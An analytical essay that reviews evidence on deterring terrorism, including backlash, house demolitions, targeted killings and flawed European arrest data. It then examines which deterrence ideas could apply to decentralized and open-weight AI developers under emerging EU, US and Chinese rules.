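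A public statement is more convincing when making it harms the speaker. In his INSS article, Lieberman describes how President Nasser was pressed at a 1964 Arab summit to help Syria and Jordan against Israel. Nasser's rivals in Syria's ruling party would have been delighted to see him back down. He still argued that it was no shame to admit that the Arabs could not yet use force, and he made a similar admission in a recorded conversation with other Arab leaders. Because he had a motive to act, lost prestige by holding back, and explained his restraint by what he expected to happen if he used force, his statements are much better evidence of deterrence than the absence of fighting along a border.

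General Udi Shani, who led an Israeli military commission on house demolitions, told The New Republic that most of the professional staff supported the policy because they had seen families turn in relatives who were planning attacks. The commission did no scientific study, and it opposed the policy for reasons that included moral concerns and public relations. The families' behaviour shows that the threat influenced some people, but the staff were more likely to hear from these families than from a young man who joined a group because the army had destroyed his neighbour's house.

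### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Governments usually retaliate after a bad month, which makes it hard to judge whether retaliation reduces attacks. Suppose a group carries out between 5 and 15 attacks a month, varying by chance around an average of 10, and the government retaliates after any month with 14 or more. The next month will average 10 attacks even if retaliation does nothing, so retaliation will seem to have worked. If attacks come in waves, the government may instead retaliate while a wave is still rising, and retaliation will seem to have caused more attacks.

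Researchers can better estimate a measure's effect by comparing districts that had it with similar districts that did not. Suppose the number of attackers from one district falls from ten to six after a new measure, while the number from similar districts without the measure falls from ten to eight. Researchers would attribute a drop of two attackers to the measure, not four. A randomized trial would be more reliable, but governments do not choose which towns to raid at random.

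### When punishment backfires

Backlash is an increase in violence caused by a measure meant to reduce it. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six British measures for both backlash and deterrence. The measures were used between 1969 and 1992 against republicans, who were fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. A statistical model estimated whether the risk of a new attack rose or fell after each measure.

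Three measures were followed by a higher risk, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, which publicizes criminology research. The first was internment, in which the authorities detained nearly 2,000 suspects. The second was a policy of treating jailed terrorists as ordinary criminals and making the local police responsible for security. The third was the shooting of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Two other measures had no clear effect. Only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops in 1972, was followed by a lower risk.

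Even that success is hard to interpret. Soldiers on the streets raise the chance of arrest, but they also make it harder to move a bomb, so attacks could have fallen even if no one was deterred. Motorman also came during the most violent year of the conflict, when some decline was likely anyway. And because each of the six measures happened only once, the researchers could not check whether repeating it would have had the same effect.

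A measure can also deter some people and provoke others. If internment had frightened 30 people out of the IRA and driven 40 into it, a study of total attacks would reflect only the net effect. A study may therefore find no effect even when a measure had two large effects that cancelled out.

In *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) used much richer data, from a new dataset of Israeli government actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. It included both repressive acts, such as raids and arrests, and conciliatory ones. They compared these actions with later Palestinian attacks in three periods: the first Palestinian uprising, the calmer years of the Oslo peace process, and the second uprising. Attacks did not fall after repression in any of the three periods, and sometimes they rose.

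Researchers have proposed several explanations for backlash. People who think a punishment is illegitimate may defy it, and people the state labels as criminals may identify more strongly with that role. In the formula, this anger raises B, the value of success.

The evidence on backlash is mixed. Dugan and Chenoweth cite Jason Lyall's finding that indiscriminate violence in Chechnya cut insurgent attacks by about 24 percent over three months. They also cite a study of the Iranian revolution in which repression reduced protests at first and increased them later. A researcher who stops counting attacks after three months could miss a backlash that takes a year to appear.

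### Destroying homes

Benmelech and colleagues' study of house demolitions is the strongest evidence that a threat of punishment can reduce terrorism. It covers the second Palestinian uprising, from 2000 to 2005, when 150 suicide attacks killed 515 people. Israel could not punish a dead bomber, so it threatened to destroy the home he left behind. In October 2001 the army demolished the home of a man who had killed 21 Israelis in Tel Aviv, and later the homes of other attackers and of people it accused of planning or assisting attacks.

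The army also demolished houses near borders, roads and settlements, mostly in Gaza, to deny cover to snipers and rocket crews. The owners had not necessarily done anything. Benmelech and his co-authors call these demolitions "precautionary" and the others "punitive".

They used data from the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem on the date and place of every punitive demolition in the period and every precautionary one in 2004 and 2005. They matched the demolitions with the home district of every suicide attacker. Their model controlled for lasting differences between districts, political changes that affected all districts at once, curfews, and targeted killings.

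A one-standard-deviation increase in punitive demolitions was followed by an 11.7 percent fall in the number of suicide attackers from an average district in the next month. An increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions was followed by a 48.7 percent rise. The two increases involved different numbers of houses, so these percentages don't show how the effects of a single demolition of each kind compare.

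The contrast between punitive and precautionary demolitions fits the idea that a threat works only with a promise to spare those who refrain. Punitive demolitions raise C, the harm from punishment, for anyone who cares about his family, and the family can expect to keep its home if he refrains. Precautionary demolitions harm people regardless of what they do, which lowers R, the value of refraining, and may give them a reason for revenge.

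The main alternative explanation is that attacks fell because soldiers who entered a town to destroy a house also arrested people there. The researchers checked this using chance delays in the approval of demolitions, and the result held. But the benefit was modest. At an average of two or three suicide attacks a month, an 11.7 percent fall everywhere would have prevented roughly one attack every three or four months. The 2010 version of *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* reported that the effect faded with time and distance. It also warned that the policy might increase other kinds of attack, which it did not measure.

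Researchers classify punitive demolitions as "selective" because the army chose houses by who had lived in them. But the people who lost their homes were mostly the attackers' relatives, and human rights groups have argued in Israel's Supreme Court that punishing them for someone else's act is a war crime. The court has repeatedly declined to interfere. Evidence that the policy deterred some bombers does not settle whether it is lawful.

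### Rewards for restraint

Dugan and Chenoweth found more promising results for conciliation. In the second uprising, more conciliatory acts were followed by fewer attacks. In the two earlier periods, a few conciliatory acts were followed by more attacks, but a larger number of acts were followed by fewer attacks. According to another summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the effects of both repression and conciliation were clearest when Israel's actions affected Palestinians in general.

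These results concern R, which Dugan and Chenoweth split into the value of people's present situation and the value of a reward they may not receive. In the earlier example, an attack was worth 20 to the group. Suppose its supporters value their present situation at 0 and a promised reward at 60. If they think they have a 50 percent chance of getting the reward, R is 30 and the group refrains. If broken promises have lowered their estimate to 20 percent, R is 12 and the group attacks.

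This may help explain the curve, because a government's first few gestures come before anyone trusts it. Early concessions may also prompt opponents of peace to attack in order to wreck it, as Hamas did in the 1990s. The data do not show which explanation is right.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A government may ease restrictions when it expects a calm month and tighten them when it has intelligence about a coming attack. Calm would then follow conciliation and violence would follow repression even if neither policy had any effect.

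### Did people change their minds, or could they no longer attack?

Prison and targeted killing reduce the number of people available to carry out attacks. They may also frighten others out of attacking. Either effect could make attacks fall, so a fall in attacks does not show whether deterrence worked.

Studies of Israel's targeted killings in the second uprising show how hard it is to tell whether deterrence worked. Hafez and Hatfield's *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?* (2006) listed four possible effects: deterrence, backlash, disruption of the group, and incapacitation, meaning the removal of people who would have attacked. It found no significant change in Palestinian violence in either direction. Kirchofer's *Targeted Killings and Compellence* describes other researchers who reached opposite conclusions. One sceptic pointed out that the number of Israeli victims reached a record after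 18 months of targeted killings, though Israel may have killed more people because the violence was getting worse.

*The Shape of Things to Come?* (Jaeger and Paserman, 2009) separates the violence that Palestinians intended from the violence they carried out. Targeted killings reduced the violence carried out, but intended violence rose when Israel killed a few leaders and fell only when it killed many. When Israel killed only a few, the killings seem to have made attacks less successful while making people more eager to attempt them, which is incapacitation or disruption combined with backlash.

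A newer study, *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025), does not separate deterrence from incapacitation. It used 177 months of Israeli data from 2009 to 2023, with a model that predicts each month's figures from those of earlier months. More imprisonment and more injuries to attackers were each followed by fewer attacks, while killing attackers had no significant effect. The article calls imprisonment a deterrent, but attacks may have fallen only because prisoners could not carry them out, rather than because anyone feared prison.

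A change in the law would be a better test. If a parliament raises the sentence for an offence from 10 years to 20, no one serves any extra time for the first 10 years, so an immediate drop in that offence would point to deterrence.

### Are arrests more effective than long sentences?

*Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism* (Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 European Union member states over 16 years. Higher arrest and conviction rates were followed by less terrorism the next year, while longer sentences did not clearly reduce terrorism and may have increased it. This seemed to confirm that the certainty of punishment (q) matters more than its severity (C) for terrorism, as it does for other crimes. But the effects were small. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that doubling the arrest rate would have reduced terrorism by only about 1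 percent.

These results are unreliable. Fitzgerald (2024) tried to reproduce them in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values* and could not. The variable meant to measure terrorist attacks took 292 different values in cases with no attacks, and tended to be lower where attacks were more common. The "arrest rate" was arrests divided by attacks, which gave Belgium a rate of 16,600 percent in 2018.

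Many figures were also missing. If a country had convicted nobody of terrorism in a given year, the dataset recorded an average sentence of zero, as though convicted terrorists there went free. Fitzgerald estimated that without these zeros, the researchers had at most 180 usable observations instead of 420. His reproductions gave effects at least 77.7 percent smaller than the published ones, and once he corrected the main problems, no effect was statistically significant.

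This does not show that arrests fail to deter. Terrorist attacks are so rare in most European countries that even a real effect would be hard to detect, and small decisions about the data can change the result. *Studying Terrorism Empirically* describes a similar problem with data on people who became extremists in the United States, where estimates of even simple probabilities varied dramatically with how much data was missing and how researchers handled the gaps.

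Pooling data from many countries may also hide differences between them. *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?* (2025) compared Canada and Sweden and found that arrests affected the risk of later violence differently in each. It concluded that findings from one country may not apply to another.

### Where the results conflict

The table shows which part of the formula each measure mainly affects.

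| Measure | Main term | What followed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internment in Northern Ireland | q, but also R for innocent people | More attacks | It happened only once |
| Operation Motorman | q, and p (the chance of success) | Fewer attacks | Troops may have blocked attacks without deterring anyone |
| Israeli repression, 1987–2004 | q and C | No change, or more attacks | Repression may respond to violence |
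| Israeli conciliation, 1987–2004 | R | Generally fewer attacks, but more after a few early gestures | Governments may concede when they expect calm |
| Punitive demolitions | C | Fewer suicide attackers for a while | Other kinds of attack may have increased |
| Precautionary demolitions | R | More suicide attackers | Only two years of data |
| Imprisonment in Israel, 2009–23 | q | Fewer attacks | Prisoners cannot attack |
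| Arrests and sentences in Europe | q and C | No reliable result | Faulty data |

The sharpest conflict concerns Israel. Dugan and Chenoweth found that repression never reduced attacks, while Benmelech and colleagues found that punitive house demolitions reduced suicide attacks. Both may be right. Dugan and Chenoweth combined many kinds of repression over 17 years, so measures that backfired could have masked one that worked. Benmelech and colleagues looked only at suicide attacks in a short period after the demolitions. If some would-be suicide bombers turned to shootings to protect their families' homes, suicide attacks would have fallen while total violence stayed the same.

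The evidence is fairly consistent that punishing innocent people increases violence, although the Chechen study is an exception. There is some evidence that targeted punishment works briefly. The evidence for conciliation is encouraging but comes mostly from one conflict. Knopf called in 2010 for more testing of the new deterrence theories, but studies since then have mostly tested government policies. Deterrence works through people's beliefs about their chances of success, the likely punishment and the reward for holding back, and these studies rarely measure those beliefs.

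### When everything counts as deterrence

Part of the problem is conceptual stretching, which means widening a term until it no longer distinguishes one thing from another. Suppose a government kills a group's commanders, guards airports, pays clerics to preach against violence and builds schools, and calls all of this deterrence. Officials can say that deterrence worked if attacks fall, and that more deterrence is needed if attacks rise. They can always point to some part of the policy that succeeded without having to find out which part failed.

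Scholars had good reasons to broaden the definition of deterrence, but Sin accepts that this brought it much closer to influence in general and created new theoretical problems. One problem is that evidence for one method can seem to support another. Dugan and Chenoweth's results favour rewards over punishment, but under a broad enough definition they would count as evidence that "deterrence works".

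#### Is war a form of deterrence?

By Lieberman's account, Janice Gross Stein objected to stretching the term "deterrence" to cover the use of force, which she argued is war. A state that has to fight has failed to discourage the attack, and calling the fighting deterrence hides that failure.

Lieberman replies that war belongs within deterrence theory because it can restore credibility when nothing else will. He again uses Egypt as his example. Nasser had taken Israel's earlier threats and raids for a bluff, but when he challenged Israel again in 1960, four years after the Sinai campaign, a largely symbolic mobilization was enough to stop him.

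His example shows that a war can make later threats more believable, but the war itself is not deterrence. It is clearer to count the 1956 war as part of what it took to establish deterrence, and Egypt's later restraint as the result. Otherwise a state that fought the same enemy every two years could call each war a step towards deterrence, even if the enemy never showed restraint.

Lieberman treats an enemy's search for a way around a threat as evidence that the threat is having an effect, and describes Israel's defeat of Egypt's changing strategies in 1967, 1969 and 1973 as the route to lasting deterrence. An enemy who switches to a less harmful method may well have been influenced by the threat. But if restraint and a new kind of attack both count as evidence that deterrence works, nothing the enemy does could be evidence that it failed.

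#### Tactics and strategies

Sin thinks the remedy is a more precise goal, and that officials should first decide whether they want to deter terrorism as a tactic or as a strategy. Deterring it as a tactic means getting a group to avoid a particular kind of attack or target, while deterring it as a strategy means getting the group to stop using terrorism to pursue its goals, or never to start.

The same act can serve either purpose. In Sin's example, a state kills a terrorist with a drone. If he was a bombmaker, the group might switch from bombings to shootings. If he was a leader who had insisted on violence, his surviving colleagues might consider another approach. Sin argues that the death itself is not the measure of success in either case, and warns against confusing deterrence with defeating the group.

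Officials should then match the means to the outcome they want. To protect one kind of target, they might threaten another missile strike or add guards. If they want to persuade a group to give up terrorism altogether, Sin recommends relying mainly on political, economic or diplomatic incentives, backed by threats, because the group needs an alternative it prefers to violence. Officials may also intend a strike as a warning to other groups, which he thinks works best if groups that stay peaceful visibly do better.

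This makes failure easier to recognize. A government that sets out to end a group's violence cannot claim success just because the group has stopped attacking embassies. Sin also notes that a group might give up terrorism and fight soldiers instead, which he does not count as success at the strategic level.

His remedy solves only part of the problem, because it still allows almost any means. The bombmaker's group may have switched to shootings because it feared another strike, or because nobody else knew how to build a bomb. Officials who are clear about the goal know what to measure, but they still need evidence of why the group changed its behaviour.

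### Testing the claim that a group "is deterred"

Anyone who hears that a group is deterred can ask:

1. **From doing what, and for how long?** A group may avoid firing rockets this month and still plan an invasion for next year.
2. **Did it want to attack, and was it able to?** If not, there was nothing to deter.
3. **What does it expect to happen if it attacks, and if it holds back?** Private documents are better evidence than speeches, and either is better than the opinion of the officials who made the threat.
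4. **Did its behaviour change after the threat, compared with similar groups or places that faced no such threat?** A fall in attacks after an unusually bad month is weak evidence.
5. **What else is it doing?** Israeli officers had reports of Hamas practising assaults in 2023 and still believed it was deterred.
6. **What would show that the claim is wrong?** Officials should name the signs in advance, such as a new training programme or a growing stock of weapons, and say how many of them it would take to change their minds.

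## Which of these ideas fit loosely organized AI developers?

Loosely organized AI developers are people who build, modify or release AI models together with no single company, owner or jurisdiction in control. Most of their work is lawful and useful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites speech models for the Māori language, a model that diagnoses crop disease offline on a farmer's phone, and a national model that a Swiss public consortium released in full. Deterrence becomes relevant only when a state has decided to prohibit a particular act, such as publishing a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

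### Who these developers are

Some AI developers work in open community projects. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). A newer project, Marin, began at Stanford University and publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. By September 2026 it had started training a 535-billion-parameter model on computers donated by a foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

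Other groups train models over the internet on scattered computers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by at least 70 participants, with about 17 contributing at a time. Anyone with at least eight high-end AI processors could join without approval. Each participant trained a copy of the model for about 20 minutes, compressed the changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them to online storage. A scoring system picked the best contributions, which everyone downloaded to update their copies. In 2024, the INTELLECT-1 run trained a 10-billion-parameter model with the same general approach, but only approved participants could join.

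Many more people modify and republish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines to retrain the existing open-weight model QwQ-32B, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the website Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025.

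Models trained over the internet are years behind the strongest ones. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, did about as well on standard tests as a model Meta released in July 2023. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet-trained models had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading companies' largest models. Computing for internet-trained models was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for the leading companies' models, but Epoch AI doubted that the groups training over the internet would catch up this decade.

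The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. On December 3, 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Companies trained these models, but a loosely organized group that wanted a very capable model would do better to modify one of them than to train its own. A state worried about dangerous capabilities therefore probably has most reason to think about the people who modify models.

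### How current AI strategy treats them

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to states. They argue that a state racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project by corrupting its training, attacking its power supply or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

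They consider "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, "less predictable", so they want governments to limit what these actors can do instead of trying to influence what they choose. Governments would license and track advanced chips. Companies would guard their models' parameters against theft, and states would agree not to allow the release of open-weight models with the skills of an expert virologist. AI services would refuse dangerous requests and check the identity of customers who need sensitive information.

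This resembles the American position of 2002, which also kept deterrence for states and proposed stopping terrorists by other means. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not reserve deterrence entirely for states. They say that identity checks deter misuse, and they suggest presuming that developers are partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause great harm, which would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards. Most loosely organized developers fall outside the definition of a rogue actor and appear in the strategy mainly as people who might publish a dangerous model because they believe in openness.

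Critics have concentrated on the threats states make against each other. They argue that a government may be unable to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous, that sabotage may only delay it, and that an attack on a data centre could start a war. For scattered developers, a more important objection is that governments may be unable to detect or stop their training runs. Tracking chips is easiest when training happens in a few large data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade if scattered training keeps improving. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe a "no off-switch" problem, in which a government would have no single point at which to stop a fully decentralized run. No run had reached that stage when they wrote. They still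 expected export controls on chips to matter, because a training run needs just as much computing when it is spread out.

Recent proposals have not worked out which threats and promises might influence developers who have no state behind them. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the top priority, but that strategy is meant to stop other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers open-weight models running on private machines and, because nobody can monitor them there, relies on controlling the chips. Özcan and colleagues include funders and open-source communities among the groups they address, and propose releasing models in tiers according to their risk.

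### Ranking the counterterrorism ideas

Of the ideas scholars developed for terrorism, separating roles seems to fit loosely organized AI developers best, followed by tailoring penalties and offers, acting early, denial, pressure on host states, and finally threats to a movement's political goals. This ranking is an inference, because there is no direct evidence about deterring them. It rests mainly on two ways these developers differ from militants. Many are identifiable people with careers and assets, and most could get much of what they want without breaking a rule.

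#### Separating roles

Davis and Jenkins divided al-Qaeda into groups of people with different things to lose. A government could do the same with an AI project if it knew who did what and how easily each person could be replaced. The table uses real projects as examples, and its last two columns are estimates.

| Role | Example | What they may fear losing | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
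| Coordinator | Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B | Career, company, standing among researchers | Hard in the middle of a run |
| Funder | The foundation that gave Marin its computing power | Money, reputation | Hard for a large run, unnecessary for a small modification |
| Computer owner | Participants in Covenant-72B | Equipment, income, access to new chips | Easy if others are waiting to join |
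| Host of files | Cloudflare, whose storage carried Covenant-72B's updates; Hugging Face | Business, legal standing | Fairly hard during a run, easy once copies have spread |
| Contributor | A programmer who retrains a published model | Job, reputation, liberty | Usually easy |

Covenant-72B shows why the choice of role matters. About 24 participants were active at a time, but the system used the work of only about 17, and its designers kept spare participants to quickly replace anyone who left. Frightening away two or three participants would have changed little. A larger loss would have slowed the run without necessarily ending it, since the organizers had to lengthen their training schedule when participation dropped. But every participant depended on one company's storage service. If that company had refused to carry the updates, the organizers would have had to rebuild part of their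 system during training.

Coordinators are also easier to find than a terrorist cell. The Covenant-72B paper lists nine authors. Kryś and colleagues estimate that startups training models this way had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Investors expect to know whom they are paying. Coordinators can be sued, fined or barred from government contracts, and they do not see losing everything as martyrdom.

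It can still be hard to establish who is in charge. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a network that rewards participants in its own digital currency. In April 2026 Covenant AI left the network and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping real control over it (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Covenant AI also alleged that Steeves could cut off a project's rewards, which he denied (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*). A government that threatened Steeves over a project he could not stop would be demanding something he could not do. But if Covenant AI was right, a network that calls itself decentralized may have a leader whom a government could hold to account.

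Computer owners who join without approval are harder to reach. Lidin and colleagues counted them by their network identifiers, which can change hands, so even the organizers could give only a minimum number.

#### Tailoring penalties and offers

Tailored deterrence would require a government to say which acts it prohibits for which models, and how each kind of developer can comply. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A rule strict enough for the most capable model would be far too strict for the smallest.

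The most promising offer is a legal safe harbour, a promise that developers who take specified steps will not face certain penalties or lawsuits. It could complement the liability that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A developer who had an independent laboratory test a model and fixed any serious problems would no longer be presumed responsible for what a stranger did with it.

The earlier formula, pB − qC < R, shows why an offer might do more than a harsher threat. Suppose a developer is certain to succeed in publishing an untested model (p = 1), values doing so at 100, and expects a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 300. Publishing is then worth 100 − 30 = 70. If the only alternative is to give up the project, R is 0 and the developer publishes. Doubling the penalty would reduce the value of publishing to 40, and the developer would still publish.

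Suppose the developer can publish lawfully after a month of testing and values that option at 80. R is then 80, so the developer waits. The threat is still necessary, because without a penalty immediate publication would be worth 100. If testing also cost the developer 30, R would fall to 50 and the developer would not wait. A government might therefore have to pay for the tests, especially when the developers are volunteers, and finish them quickly.

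Developers would also have to believe the promise. One prosecution of a group that had followed the rules could make the others doubt it, just as American donors to Muslim charities stopped trusting that lawful gifts were safe. The offer also wouldn't influence someone who wants to use a model to kill people, because that person doesn't want a tested, safer model.

Criticism from other developers could reinforce a safe harbour. A developer who has spent years building a reputation for open research may care more about colleagues' opinions than about a small fine. Such criticism would probably be more persuasive from respected insiders than from officials, as in the arguments over al-Qaeda's violence.

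#### Acting early

Trager and Zagorcheva advised governments to threaten action against the early stages of a plot. For an AI model, the stages might be obtaining computers or an existing model, training, testing and publishing. A government would need to modestly penalize a clearly defined act before publication, such as skipping a required test.

A penalty that depends on later misuse would be a much weaker deterrent than a penalty for skipping a test. If a developer thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would use the model in a disaster and investigators would trace it back to the developer, a penalty of 10,000 would be an expected loss of only 10. A penalty of 200 for skipping a test, with a 50 percent chance of detection, would be an expected loss of 100.

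Large open projects make early action easier because they announce their work. Marin publishes its progress during training, and Open Athena announced three months in advance when it expected its main training phase to end. Officials would have time to explain the rules and offer help with testing. If they waited until the run was under way and then demanded that it stop, they would be attempting compellence, and the group would already have spent much of its money and effort.

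Small modifications give governments much less warning than large training runs. Someone can download a model and retrain it at home, and the download looks like thousands of others. Screening would also produce many false alarms. If a government wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 200,000 text models on Hugging Face, it would put about 2,000 lawful projects under suspicion. Early action is therefore more promising for large training runs than for small modifications, which probably matter most.

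#### Denial

Before publication, denial would require controlling something the project needs, most obviously advanced chips. Twenty participants with eight chips each would need 160, and a training run near the frontier would need vastly more. A group that doesn't expect to get enough chips may not try. Limiting how fast chips communicate looks less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth as much bandwidth between machines.

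The main difficulty is displacement, because a group that cannot train its own model can modify one from Moonshot AI or Amazon, which would probably be more capable than anything the group could have trained. To deny these groups dangerous capabilities, a state would have to influence what those companies release, so that the easiest substitute was safe.

Once a model is published, denial can no longer depend on keeping it from people, because anyone with a copy can share it. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also remove its safeguards at little cost. Defenders can still use the kind of denial that Sin calls resilience, which makes the model less useful for harm. For example, companies that make DNA can refuse to supply known pathogens, and software firms can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. These measures may discourage a would-be attacker, but they do little to deter a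 developer who publishes for the sake of openness and has no interest in an attack.

#### Pressure on host states

Indirect deterrence requires a government that can control the developers and would rather do so than face the consequences. Strong states meet the first condition. China, for example, could probably stop a company such as Moonshot AI from publishing a model. It might not want to, because popular open-weight models bring a country influence and business. The United States has a similar interest in models from American companies.

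A narrow prohibition has better prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction out of self-preservation. No government gains if a terrorist can download an AI that is expert in making viruses, so each might restrain its own developers if the others did the same. This would be more a bargain between states than a threat against a state that hosts the developers.

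Pressure on a host government would be least useful against a training run with participants in many countries. If one government made its citizens quit, others could take their places, and no government may know where all the participants live. The companies that store files or rent out processors are better intermediaries, because they have offices and customers and can act without fighting anyone. They would need a precise description of what to refuse, because a company that feared punishment for any mistake might turn away every small developer.

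#### Threatening political goals

Many of these developers have a cause. Kryś and colleagues describe the aim of decentralized AI as widening access and counterbalancing the largest companies. Under Trager and Zagorcheva's approach, a state could threaten that cause by warning that it would ban open-weight models after a single dangerous release. The developers' aims also overlap with what a state could accept, since it can allow most open models while prohibiting a few.

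For this to work, developers would have to believe that their own restraint could prevent a ban and that other developers would hold back too. Neither belief is likely. Suppose a developer would count a ban as a loss of 100 but thinks one more release raises the chance of a ban by only one percentage point. The expected loss is 1, which almost any reason to publish would outweigh. Developers also have little reason to expect restraint from each other, because nobody can expel a stranger who has downloaded a model the way the Moro Islamic Liberation Front's leaders could expel foreign militants.

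The threat would also punish the Māori broadcaster and the Swiss consortium for something they did not do and could not prevent. A state can put the cause at risk more fairly by giving individual projects something that helps the cause, such as time on public supercomputers, and withdrawing that support only from a project that breaks the rules.

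## Where does the comparison with AI developers break down?

A government can punish a project for breaking a rule only if the rule defines what the project must not do. This is easy with terrorism, because bombing an airliner is a crime everywhere. Publishing an AI model is usually legal, and governments disagree about when it should be illegal. The comparison also weakens because nobody can withdraw a published model, and because most people who publish one don't want to hurt anyone.

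### No agreed forbidden act

A threat needs a trigger, an act that the other side knows will bring the penalty. Tailored deterrence and early action both depend on a trigger, but in late 2026 the European Union, the United States and China each treated open models differently.

The EU has the clearest rule. Its AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, whether the model is open or closed. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to do so. As Özcan and colleagues explain, the voluntary code that helps companies comply concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release, because open models are hard to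 monitor afterwards. The Act does not forbid open release as such. People who modify models usually escape its stricter duties, because under guidelines from July 2025 the Commission generally treats them as the developers of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

The White House finished a framework in August for testing advanced AI models before release but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempted open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that companies would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that officials might review open-weight models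 later if their capabilities jumped. Developers could not look up how large a jump would prompt such a review.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. In answers to journalists, published in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. Developers who wanted to open-source other listed AI technologies would get an almost automatic licence. The ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that is already public. From the day of the announcement until the final rules take effect, companies must register before they license a listed technology for use abroad.

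Someone who publishes the same model in three places could therefore face three different sets of duties, and publishing isn't plainly a crime in any of those places. Vague rules can even push a developer towards the riskier choice. In the earlier example, the developer tested because a tested release was worth 80 and an untested one only 70. If the rule is so unclear that the developer sees an 8 percent chance of the 300 penalty even after testing, the tested release is worth 80 − 24 = 56, and the developer skips the test.

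Legislators can write a clearer rule, and some are trying. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three measures that would let the US government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would set mandatory safety standards for models, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congress had passed none of the three, and it also faced pressure to support open models. In September, lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open-source models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On December 2, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) described the Business Software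 Alliance's case for keeping open-weight models available.

Any trigger will also be imperfect. A limit on computing power is easy to check, but it catches large harmless models and misses small dangerous modifications. A limit on capability is closer to what governments care about, but people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. Xinhua noted that companies and the White House might already interpret "most advanced" differently.

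### Who is responsible for a stranger's crime?

Someone who plants a bomb intends the harm. But a developer may publish a model in one country, a second person may strip out its safeguards in another, and a third may use the result to write ransomware. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people often modify and redistribute open-weight models many times across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable. They report that modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and that people have altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

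Deterrence by punishment is weaker when someone else uses a developer's published model to commit a crime, because punishing the developer looks unfair to many people even when the facts are clear. The debate over states that guard their uranium badly raised a similar question, but a state that loses uranium has failed in a duty everyone agrees it has, while a developer who publishes a model has done what universities and companies do openly every week.

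One argument for holding developers responsible is that they could foresee the misuse. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their ordinary use carries likely and foreseeable risks, which companies should have to reduce to acceptable levels. The opposite view is that responsibility belongs to the person who chose to commit the crime, as it would if he had learned his methods from a library book. The library-book comparison is weaker for a model that can answer questions and correct mistakes than for a small model that adds little to what a search engine would provide.

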